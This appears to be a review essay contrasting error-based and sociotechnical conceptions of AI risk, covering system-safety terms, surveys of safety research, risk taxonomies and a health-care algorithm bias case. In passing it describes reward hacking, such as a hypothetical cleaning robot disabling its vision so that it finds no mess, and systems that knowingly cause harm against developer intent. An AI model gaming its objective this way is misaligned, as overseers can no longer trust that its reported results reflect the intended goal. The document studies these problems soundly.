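# Technical Error and Sociotechnical Harm: Two Conceptions of AI Risk and What It Means to Call a System Safe

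## The two conceptions and the terms they use

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy aimed at keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People who work on it disagree about where the harm comes from. On the error-based conception, AI risk is mainly the risk that systems will behave in ways their designers did not intend, and making a system safe means preventing that behaviour. On the sociotechnical conception, risk arises from a technical system together with the people, organisations, incentives and rules around it. On this view, a model can work as its designers intended, pass its tests, and still contribute to a wrongful arrest or a denial of care. The disagreement affects what developers test before a release and what a company or government is entitled to mean when it calls a system safe.

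### Risk as error

The best-known early statement of the error-based conception is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published in June 2016 by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to move the discussion away from speculation about superintelligent machines and towards problems that researchers could already run experiments on. The paper describes an accident, "very broadly", as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind but the system built for that task "produced harmful and unexpected results". Its introduction defines accidents more narrowly, as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people specify the wrong objective function (the formula that a system learns to maximise), take too little care over the learning process, or make other implementation errors in machine learning. If a hospital used a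 sound diagnostic model carelessly and patients came to unexpected harm, that could count as an accident under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, which requires the fault to lie in the machine learning.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts safety problems by where in the design process things went wrong and illustrates them with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is faster (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Perfect learning from unlimited data would not help, since the robot is already maximising the objective it was given.

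Sometimes the designer can recognise the right behaviour, but checking for it often is impractical. For example, an office cleaning robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers but set aside stray phones. It can ask staff only occasionally whether they have lost anything, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers.

Learning can also go wrong when the objective is correct. A robot that experiments with mopping strategies might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and one that learned to clean on factory floors might use the same harsh cleaning materials in an office.

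In all these cases a designer has a reasonable purpose and the machine fails to serve it. Amodei and his co-authors knew that such failures were only part of AI risk. They list concerns about the privacy, security, fairness, economic and military implications of autonomous systems, and say that they strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, before turning to accidents as "another class of problem". The paper also notes that public discussions often refer to the mitigation of accident risk as "AI safety", and later critics attack this equation.

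The paper also claims that systems that simply give a recommendation to a human user typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", while systems that control the world directly can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. Someone who holds the sociotechnical conception would dispute the first point and want to know who receives the recommendation, how many that person handles in a day, and what happens to anyone who overrules one.

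### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The idea of a sociotechnical system came out of British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of how mechanisation had changed work underground. According to the summary of the study in *The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology* (Lund, Johansson and Lööw, 2024), miners using the older "hand-got" method worked at the coal face in small groups with their own internal leadership and gained experience of the whole mining cycle. The longwall method replaced these groups with teams of 40 to 50 men on three shifts. Each man had a specific task, the men worked far apart, and nobody could see the entire operation.

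Lund and colleagues say that productivity fell as a result. Trist's own recollection is milder. Trist (1981) writes in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that productivity in the nationalised coal industry of the time failed to rise in step with mechanisation, that men were leaving the mines in large numbers, and that absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. He and Bamforth got the idea from an exception, a newly opened seam in South Yorkshire where the men had gone back to working in largely self-regulating groups, at a higher level of mechanisation than before. They swapped roles and shifts and needed little supervision. Absenteeism there was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high. Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction depended on the "goodness of fit" between the people and the equipment, so studying either separately would not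 explain the result.

*Alternative Work Organizations*, a later Tavistock study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, came fairly close to a controlled test of this. It compared two longwall panels in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same jobs. On one panel, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men shared a single pay note and rotated between tasks.

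| | Separate groups | One shared group |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts lost to absence of all kinds | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

Allowing for the first panel's less efficient haulage raises its output figure to 78%, which still leaves a large gap. The machinery had not changed between the panels. The gap arose because each group of workers did roughly what its pay rewarded. Cutters, who were paid by yards cut, left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers, who were paid by tons filled, gave little thought to how their roof supports would hinder the next shift. About a quarter of the men's time at that face went on extra work that one group had made for another.

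Trist and colleagues acknowledge that, with only one panel of each kind, the comparison can establish the direction of the effect but not its size. Shifts lost to accidents are also a rough measure of danger, since unhappy men may stay off longer for the same injury. Still, the case clearly illustrates the term, because technology, people and organisation jointly produced the outcome.

The word "sociotechnical" has since become looser. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf (2024) complain that government documents on AI sometimes leave it undefined, and that some technologists use it to dismiss social problems they don't want to take responsibility for. They want to reserve the word for an empirical method, observing how a technology operates in its setting, and deny that it is a synonym for "ethical" or "good". They also distinguish it from the truism that technology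 affects society, which treats the two as separate things that occasionally meet. On their account, technical analysis is still necessary to find out whether the code works and meets the customer's specification.

### Losses, hazards and reliability

Several terms in the dispute come from system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system. The hypothetical case of a police force that searches for suspects with a face-matching program illustrates most of them.

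A **loss** is an outcome that those affected want to avoid, such as the arrest of an innocent person. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one widely taught method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell analysts to describe a loss without naming components or specific causes, so that nobody decides in advance what produced it.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a **hazard** as a system state or set of conditions that "will lead to an accident (loss)" when it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. In the police force, the hazard might be that detectives treat a match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. This usually does no harm, but it leads to a loss when the program matches the wrong person and that person has no alibi.

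Thomas uses "accident" for any "undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss", a definition that doesn't mention a designer. For Amodei and colleagues, whether a harm is an accident depends partly on what the designer expected, so a harm that the designer foresaw and accepted is not an accident. Readers of both literatures can easily miss this difference.

**Reliability** is how consistently a component does what its specification says. A face recognition program is reliable if its specification allows one false match per 1,000 comparisons and it never exceeds that rate. But if a detective uses it to compare one face with a million photographs, it can return about 1,000 wrong people without malfunctioning. Conversely, a much less reliable program might lead to no wrongful arrests if the police force requires independent evidence before every arrest and enforces that rule. *System Safety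 and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes this point with a maxim from the engineer Nancy Leveson: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that work on AI routinely treats reliability and safety as the same thing.

Reliability may still matter to safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that much of the field mistakes reliability for safety, but it also reports Leveson's view that improving reliability was a good proxy for improving safety when most accidents involved component failure. How closely AI systems resemble those older systems is an empirical question.

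**Model-level evaluation** means testing a model's outputs without considering its users or setting. For the face-matching program, it could mean testing it on 10,000 labelled pairs of photographs and counting the errors. The count would be the same whether detectives treat a match as a lead or as proof.

**Alignment** means getting an AI system to pursue the goals or values that people intend it to have. The cleaning robot that covers messes so that it can't see them is misaligned, while one that cleans them up is aligned, at least in this respect. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes value alignment researchers as asking whether an agent's programmed objective matches the objectives of "relevant humans or humanity as a whole". The choice between these two groups matters because a system can closely match the aims of the organisation that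 runs it while the people it affects have had no say in those aims.

### Three claims that travel together

Critics of the error-based conception tend to combine a descriptive claim, a causal claim and a normative claim. Raji and Dobbe's short workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes all three claims while using real cases to re-examine three of the five problems from 2016. The claims need to be separated because different evidence bears on each.

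The descriptive claim is that the field defines risk as error. Raji and Dobbe take AI safety to mean preventing failures that occur when a system's behaviour departs unexpectedly "from designer intent". Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) criticises rhetoric that presents safety as "a purely technical process". One would check the claim by looking at what researchers publish, what funders pay for and what laboratories test, preferably with a fixed scheme for sorting the work. A definition in one influential paper is weak evidence about a whole field, especially ten years later.

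The causal claim is that most serious harm comes from something other than technical error. Raji and Dobbe conclude that reports of the cases they studied hardly ever blame a technical malfunction. They picked a handful of cases to fit the 2016 categories, so their evidence can show that such harm happens but not how often. Accident investigations, incident records and trials with real users can add to this evidence, but more data won't remove two difficulties. When software fails and a supervisor also fails to catch it, somebody has to decide which failure counts as the cause. And "most serious" may include catastrophes that have never happened, about which a record of past incidents provides almost no evidence.

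The normative claim is that the field, or the use of the word "safe", should change. Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, and wrote that only a sociotechnical approach can "truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI". Chen and Metcalf would hold developers, deployers and regulators accountable for how machines reshape and sometimes harm the social systems they enter, as well as for how the machines run. Counting incidents cannot settle what people ought to do, but it would help a good deal to know whether wider methods of assessment find hazards that model tests miss, and at what cost, and what the public expects when a system is called "safe".

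One can accept any of these claims without the others. A researcher could grant that most harm arises outside the model and still see no reason for the field to change, arguing that specialists do better work when they focus on one class of problem and leave the rest to others. Amodei and colleagues proposed roughly this division of labour. Someone else might expect the worst harms to come from technical error and still object when a company calls a product safe because of its benchmark scores.

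### A different question from present and future harm

The distinction between the sociotechnical and error-based conceptions is separate from the distinction between present harms and future catastrophe. Andrus and colleagues compare several branches of AI research and treat time-scale and level of abstraction as two separate differences between them. Much research on fairness in machine learning, for instance, concerns harm that is happening now, but its technical side stays close to the error-based conception because it looks for the causes in individual models and their imperfect data. Amodei and colleagues expected their approach to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

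The sociotechnical conception covers future harms as well as present ones. Critch, an AI researcher concerned with human extinction, argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field, including alignment, spares its members from having to worry about how others will apply their work. The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* describes one way this kind of harm could arise, called the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy, so the incentive to deploy it grows. In the speaker's example, a developer stands to make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The developer keeps the money, while the whole world shares the risk. If this is right, partial progress on alignment could make a catastrophe more likely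 for a while, though the argument is based on reasoning about incentives rather than observation.

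## How the field defines and practises AI safety

The claim that AI safety researchers define risk as error could be about which harms they study or how they study them. Reviews of the published literature give limited support to the claim about harms, at least in recent years, and considerably more to the claim about methods.

### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) respond to a different complaint, that AI safety is mostly about human extinction. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work, for papers containing a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "deploy" or "delete". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11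 influential papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". After screening titles and abstracts and then reading full texts, they kept 383.

These papers cover eight types of risk, classified under a scheme that builds on one from DeepMind. The most common type was noisy data and outliers. Next came lack of monitoring (including models nobody can interpret), misspecified systems, weak control over a system's goals, unsafe exploration by learning agents, adversarial attacks and conditions that change after training. The rarest was "undesirable behaviour", such as an agent tampering with its own reward. This category includes the few papers that directly address extinction.

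This range supports their argument that safety research covers much more than extinction risk. But it looks much narrower when the question is whether the field treats risk as error, because nearly all the types describe a model that performs badly or an attack that makes it do so. The exceptions are some papers on privacy violations and others on whether a system is safe in the broader context of its deployment.

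The range of methods was also narrow. The largest group of papers developed algorithms and tested them on data, the next largest trained agents in simulations, and the third produced benchmarks, datasets and frameworks for finding weaknesses in models. About 10% offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without any experiment. Relatively few papers tested robots or other physical systems in the real world. Yet when Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which words occur together in the abstracts, the largest cluster was about people, health, society, trust and accountability. They interpreted this cluster as describing the field's motivation.

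Some of this narrowness comes from how the review selected papers. It excluded work tied to one application domain, which would rule out most fieldwork, such as a study of how nurses at a particular hospital respond to an automated alarm. The search term "robust" also brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning research by people who may not think of themselves as safety researchers. Databases of peer-reviewed work miss much of what AI companies and independent institutes publish.

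The same two researchers dealt with that last problem in a larger comparison, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). They added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, bringing the total to 1,780 safety papers. They compared these with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, collecting both sets up to July 2025. One of them labelled every paper from its title and abstract, in random order.

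The topics had widened. Systemic risks that accumulate over time were now among the more common specific concerns in the safety papers, and both literatures included work on weak international coordination of AI governance. The two literatures were also converging on a measure of similarity in meaning, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers rather than the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that this may only reflect AI writing tools making all scientific prose sound alike.

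The two groups still differed in their methods. Ethics researchers frequently involve the people a system affects in its design or testing, an approach "almost completely absent" from the safety papers. Even when both groups work on the same problem, their aims tend to differ. Ethics researchers want explanations of a model's decisions so that people can hold somebody accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent failures. On governance, ethics papers are mostly about who is liable, and safety papers are more often about keeping a system robust and reliable throughout its life.

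This is the best evidence available for the descriptive claim, but it may miss some participatory work. An abstract may not mention that the researchers consulted users. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside the framing "sociotechnical AI safety" because they found it unclear what the term means in practice, and one would expect to find participatory work under that framing.

### Separate communities

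One possible reason methods haven't spread between AI safety and AI ethics is that researchers in the two fields seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the two groups had mixed at random, the figure would have been around half.

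The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller assigned papers to a side by counting keywords, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists. They report that the best-connected 1% of authors appear on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics, which they take as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the structure of the co-authorship network, not from the divide between safety and ethics. The low rate of collaboration across the boundary is a more robust result.

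In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe how one side of this divide sustains itself. They studied people drawn to AI safety by effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and the study of existential risk. The study draws on the web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions through which this community forms and passes on its ideas. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and have merged several overlapping groups into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

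They open with a hypothetical computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, joins a company that builds language models, and then finds safety research on the community's own forums. Someone on this path could learn which problems matter and what a good answer looks like without meeting a researcher who studies how hospitals or police forces use software. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

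Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics, out of their analysis, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* describes the journal issue in which their article appeared as openly critical of the industry's influence over computer science. They also studied a different population from the one in the literature reviews, which include work on noisy data and image classifiers by many people who probably have no connection with effective altruism.

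Andrus and colleagues supply some of the missing comparison. They traced how three research communities each came to organise themselves around one danger.

AI safety researchers feared that machines would become too capable for their designers to control, and came to focus on the risk of human extinction. They responded with forecasts and with mathematical work on value alignment, some of it borrowed from economic game theory.

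Researchers on fairness in machine learning focused on inequality. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica had highlighted racial disparities in the use of machine learning for pretrial detention decisions, and legal scholars had argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. The researchers wrote formal criteria for fairness, some of which are incompatible with each other.

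Researchers on human-in-the-loop autonomy, such as robots and self-driving cars, came to focus on physical accidents, a concern they partly inherited from aerospace. Their solutions treat people as a source of uncertainty. For example, a car changing lanes might predict what nearby drivers will do, and fall back on a mathematical safety criterion if they do something else.

On this account, all three communities turned a worry about society into something they could calculate. Fairness researchers went furthest in questioning this habit, and were increasingly willing to discuss cases, such as face recognition by police, where a technical fix might not be desirable. Andrus and colleagues read selected work from 2021 and earlier and did not count how often the habit appeared, so their history can't show how common it was. If they are broadly right, though, the neglect of organisations and institutions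 has more to do with how computer scientists are trained to pose problems than with anything peculiar to AI safety.

### How leading documents sort risks

Governments and companies rely on a few documents to define what counts as AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came from the most widely endorsed process, guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malfunctions as cases where a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters, and systemic risks as broader harms to society from widespread deployment.

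Only the malfunctions category fits the error-based conception closely, and it takes up about a quarter of the pages on risk. The table compares the 2026 edition with the 2025 one. Its entries for 2025 are based on the summary in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, which criticises that edition's emphasis on technical remedies.

| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
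| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Criminal use of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks | 26 |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control | 13 |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets, global research divide, market concentration and single points of failure, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour markets, human autonomy | 12 |

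The 2026 edition cuts the systemic category from six topics to two and no longer lists bias among the malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the narrower scope. They chose to focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and to leave broader concerns to other assessments, including the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Roytburg and Miller had accused international safety reports of largely neglecting bias and fairness. Their criticism fits the 2026 edition better than the 2025 edition they cited, which did cover bias.

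It is reasonable for expert panels to divide the work between them, but choosing risks because they are new can exclude serious, well-documented harms that don't arise at the frontier. The face-matching program from the previous section is outside the scope of the 2026 edition simply because it isn't a general-purpose system.

Google DeepMind's account of its own approach is unusually explicit about what a technical safety programme leaves out. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, restrict themselves to "severe harm", meaning incidents serious enough to harm humanity significantly. They distinguish four areas:

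- Misuse occurs when a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, when the system did not know that the outputs would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. Their example is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
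- Structural risks arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

DeepMind's strategy addresses only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside because they form "a much bigger category, often with each risk requiring a bespoke approach", and because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. They don't expect a single technical solution to structural risks, but they think alignment research would help regulators by making it possible to hold models to loosely worded rules.

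They exclude mistakes for nearly the opposite reason. Standard safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI. They admit that this is partly because "severe harm" is such a high bar. They also list four remedies: more capable systems, automatic checks on a system's actions, staged deployment, and not deploying AI where the stakes are extreme. The last two are decisions that organisations make, often under commercial pressure, and Shah and colleagues warn of a possible race to the bottom on safety. Mistakes are less of a solved problem than they assume if companies don't make those decisions well.

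Of the four areas, mistakes most resemble the accidents in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", such as a cleaning robot putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Nine years later, a leading laboratory treated such failures as a secondary concern and concentrated on human or artificial adversaries. Critics who address only the 2016 definition are therefore criticising a view the field has partly moved away from. However, the field still defines risks by what the developer intended. Shah and colleagues define misuse, misalignment and mistakes this way, so a harm that the developer foresaw and accepted can enter their scheme only as a structural risk.

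Some harms fit none of DeepMind's areas. Suppose the face-matching program picks out the wrong man and a detective arrests him. The detective isn't using the program to cause harm, and the program doesn't know that the match is wrong. Its output doesn't cause the arrest directly, because the detective has to act on it. Nor is the harm structural by DeepMind's test, since one detective could have prevented it by checking an alibi. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive, and a wrongful arrest is far below their threshold for severity. But larger harms can be left out for the same reason. If an engineer had approved the instruction that overloaded the transmission line, the power cut would arguably no longer be a mistake in DeepMind's sense either.

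### "Sociotechnical" as a description of model behaviour

Research labelled "sociotechnical" may still be about models alone. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, July 2026) reviews 281 papers published between 2022 and 2025 in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing. Dönmez and Falenska used keywords and topic clusters to narrow 37,260 abstracts to 790, and three annotators then read the remaining titles and abstracts. The paper describes sociotechnical alignment as concerning "the social desirability of AI behavior".

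When annotators recorded what kind of behaviour each paper was trying to produce, the label they used most often was "underspecified". In a separate sorting by topic, 75 papers fell under learning from and optimising for human preferences, 45 under bias and stereotypes, and 32 under resistance to harmful requests. Another 66 dealt with values, morality or culture. The papers on harmful requests often took their standards of harm from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suited a different population or setting.

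Almost all of this research is about what a model outputs, and very little is about the organisation that deploys the model or what that organisation gains from doing so. Chen and Metcalf wanted to reserve "sociotechnical" for observing a technology in its setting, which is nearly the opposite of testing a model's answers to a moral questionnaire. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (wa Nkongolo, 2026) applies the same phrase, "sociotechnical alignment", to institutions as well as models.

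The review is weaker evidence of how researchers use the word "sociotechnical" than it might seem, because Dönmez and Falenska applied the label themselves, and a paper could qualify by mentioning "alignment" and "preferences" without containing the word. The review also drew on language-processing conferences, where one would expect to find research on model outputs. Still, counting papers on sociotechnical alignment would greatly overstate the field's interest in organisations.

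### Absence from documents and absence from the work

How far the charge of neglect holds depends on who belongs to the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that counts any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety, and argues that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. Under that definition, the papers from the ethics conferences count as safety research, and the charge is mostly wrong because there are about as many of them as papers from the safety side. If the field is instead the people and institutions that use the name "AI safety", the charge is overstated about topics but largely right about methods.

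Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and say that effective governance should complement them, so the absence of structural risks from DeepMind's strategy is weak evidence that nobody is working on them. Some people clearly are, since the safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected include work from the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, whose researchers study policy and institutions. The lack of participatory methods is different because it appeared across 1,780 papers from dozens of organisations, none of which had said that others were responsible for consulting affected people.

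When technical researchers and social scientists divide the work, each group also needs to learn what the other finds. A technical team that leaves hospital workflows to social scientists, for example, has to hear from them before it releases a model for hospitals. The low rate of joint authorship suggests that such contact is uncommon, though researchers can read each other's work without co-authoring papers.

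Budgets and headcounts would be a better guide to priorities than publications, but none of these studies measures either, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among their open questions. Paper counts are a poor substitute, particularly for companies, because a company may publish dozens of papers on interpretability while leaving its research on how customers use its products unpublished.

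## Can a system that works as intended be unsafe?

System safety and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" define an accident differently, so definitions alone can't settle whether a system that works as intended can be unsafe. Two more useful questions are whether a competent search for errors would miss some real harms, and what anyone gains by calling those harms safety problems.

### Harm that nobody can see

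In *AI Safety*, Deepak P (2024) approaches the question through the everyday meaning of "safe". He wrote after Britain hosted an AI safety summit in late 2023 and both Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. In the narrowest sense, he suggests, safety means quality control, where developers test software and remove bugs until it works as expected. A more demanding sense adds resistance to attackers, which developers check by red teaming, or having their own staff attack the system before release. Beyond that, "safe" suggests that nothing undesirable visibly happens.

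In his example, an AI system rejects a woman's job application for reasons that correlate with gender or race. No hacker has interfered with the software, and it may have no bug, since nobody told it to check for such correlations. The rejection harms her, but she may never learn the reason, and without it she has little chance of proving discrimination. If thousands of applicants are in her position, the result is a structural harm that tests for bugs, tests for attacks and checks for visible harm would all miss.

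Deepak P calls the woman's rejection a harm of misalignment because the system doesn't reflect the public consensus against discrimination. But alignment is a central topic of technical safety research, so many safety researchers would regard this harm as part of their field. This weakens his criticism, which fits government documents better than it fits the research field.

His point about visibility is stronger. He complains that people in the safety debate have barely asked developers to disclose the code and training data, the system's objective, or the reasons for each decision.

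Lazar and Nelson wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?* that people use unchecked digital technologies to gain power and profit at the expense of democracy, social justice and human rights, and that making advanced AI safe means protecting those values too. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage as typical of a shift towards broader definitions. If both claims are true, research that only makes models behave as intended can't make AI safe, because the people giving the instructions may be the ones causing harm.

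The statement about power and profit is a factual claim that we can check against cases. The other is a proposal about what "safe" should cover, and someone could accept the facts and still reject it. Lazar still sees a need for technical work. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that he told a meeting at Stanford that the best hope lies in combining technical work with an equally solid understanding of incentives and power.

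### An accurate prediction that overlooked sick patients

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply programs of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The researchers compared the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' health in the year the scores were meant to predict.

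The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 against 3.8). Their diabetes and high blood pressure were also more severe. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

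The bias arose because the developers trained the program to predict medical spending as a stand-in for illness. They had left race out of the data, and the program predicted spending accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generate about $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate predictions of spending understated Black patients' needs. Poverty can make it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and earlier research suggests that mistrust and discrimination also reduce the care that Black patients receive.

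The usual tests would not have caught this. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used programs, including this one, it measured how well they predicted cost. Human review also made little difference. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling any patient above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Drawing patients at random from each score band, at the same enrollment rates, would have given 18.3%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

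The 46.5% figure relies on hindsight, since the simulation used illness data that no program could have had in advance. To find out what a real predictor could achieve, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors in the same way, each with a different target. One target was "avoidable" costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the program predicts | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
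|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients, but the share is still well below 46.5%. The researchers measured who qualified for help but not what happened to the people who missed out, so we can't tell from their results how many patients became sicker or died as a result.

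### Was it just the wrong objective?

A defender of the error-based conception can argue that this case fits their view. The program was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but its developers gave it the wrong thing to predict, and patients lost out in a way that nobody seems to have intended. That looks like an accident in the 2016 sense, caused by a wrong objective function.

The repair supports this diagnosis. The manufacturer confirmed the results in its own national data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a new target that combined health with cost. They changed nothing else in the model. Under the original target, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Under the new target, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

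The rejoinder largely succeeds here, because a technical change removed most of the bias without first requiring a reform of American medicine. *Bias in the Machine?* warns that ignoring the institutions around a biased system leads to "solutionism", Evgeny Morozov's term for treating social problems as if they had neat technical solutions. An 84% reduction in bias counts against that charge, although the new target did nothing about the unequal spending that caused the bias.

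Even so, nobody could have recognised that the objective was wrong just by testing how well the model met it. Someone had to know that equally ill patients receive unequal care, and had to obtain the program's inputs, its objective and the patients' later health records, which outsiders can rarely do. Disclosing the objective would have helped a lot, but explaining individual decisions probably wouldn't have, because each patient would have seen a sensible-looking list of past bills and diagnoses.

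The rejoinder also depends on everyone agreeing about what the program was for. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost "reasonable", because the extra care was partly meant to save money. If saving money was the aim, predicting cost was arguably the right objective, even though it meant overlooking some sick patients. The researchers reply that such care saves money mainly by preventing medical crises, so avoidable costs might be a better target even on financial grounds. That is a good reply to a hospital that wants to save money efficiently, but it leaves open how much weight the hospital should give to savings and how much to patients' needs.

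### Whose intention counts?

The manufacturer, the hospital's managers, the insurers, the doctors and the patients may all have wanted different things from the program. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* raises the same problem for alignment generally. An AI system might be aligned with its buyer, its most frequent users, the people it affects, or the people the company's lawyers consider the greatest legal risk.

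A result from technical safety research shows why the choice matters. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a person whose wellbeing depends on several independent features of the world, but who can only write down an objective that includes some of them. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a process that keeps maximising this incomplete objective will eventually make things arbitrarily bad by the person's own standards, because it sacrifices the omitted features to increase the included ones.

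Valenzuela and Harding describe how Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the same mathematics at the Stanford meeting, replacing one person who has many concerns with many people who have one concern each. In this version, anyone whose concern the designer leaves out will eventually be worse off than before.

The argument is clever because it starts from premises that technical researchers already accept and reaches a conclusion that their critics want. How well it applies to real systems is less clear, because the proof assumes that the features are independent. Valenzuela and Harding note that relaxing this assumption might avoid the conclusion. Health and cost, for example, are strongly correlated, so a program that predicts cost still finds many sick people. In the table above, its top group has 10.5% of all chronic conditions, which is worse than 14.8% but far from arbitrarily bad.

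### When the deployer wants the outcome

A harm counts as an error only if it defeated somebody's purpose. Deepak P considers some AI intentionally harmful, including racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing, and software that sets gig workers' pay to maximise a platform's profits. He doesn't show what the operators intended, and the cases differ. An insurer might want accurate prices and merely tolerate the discrimination that comes with them, while the gig platform may make its profit by keeping pay low.

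Suppose the platform's managers know what drivers will earn, and the software does what they asked. Nobody specified the wrong objective, and nothing unexpected happened. Making the software more reliable, or aligning it more closely with the platform's goals, would hold wages down more consistently. This illustrates Critch's warning that alignment researchers need to keep worrying about how others will apply their work.

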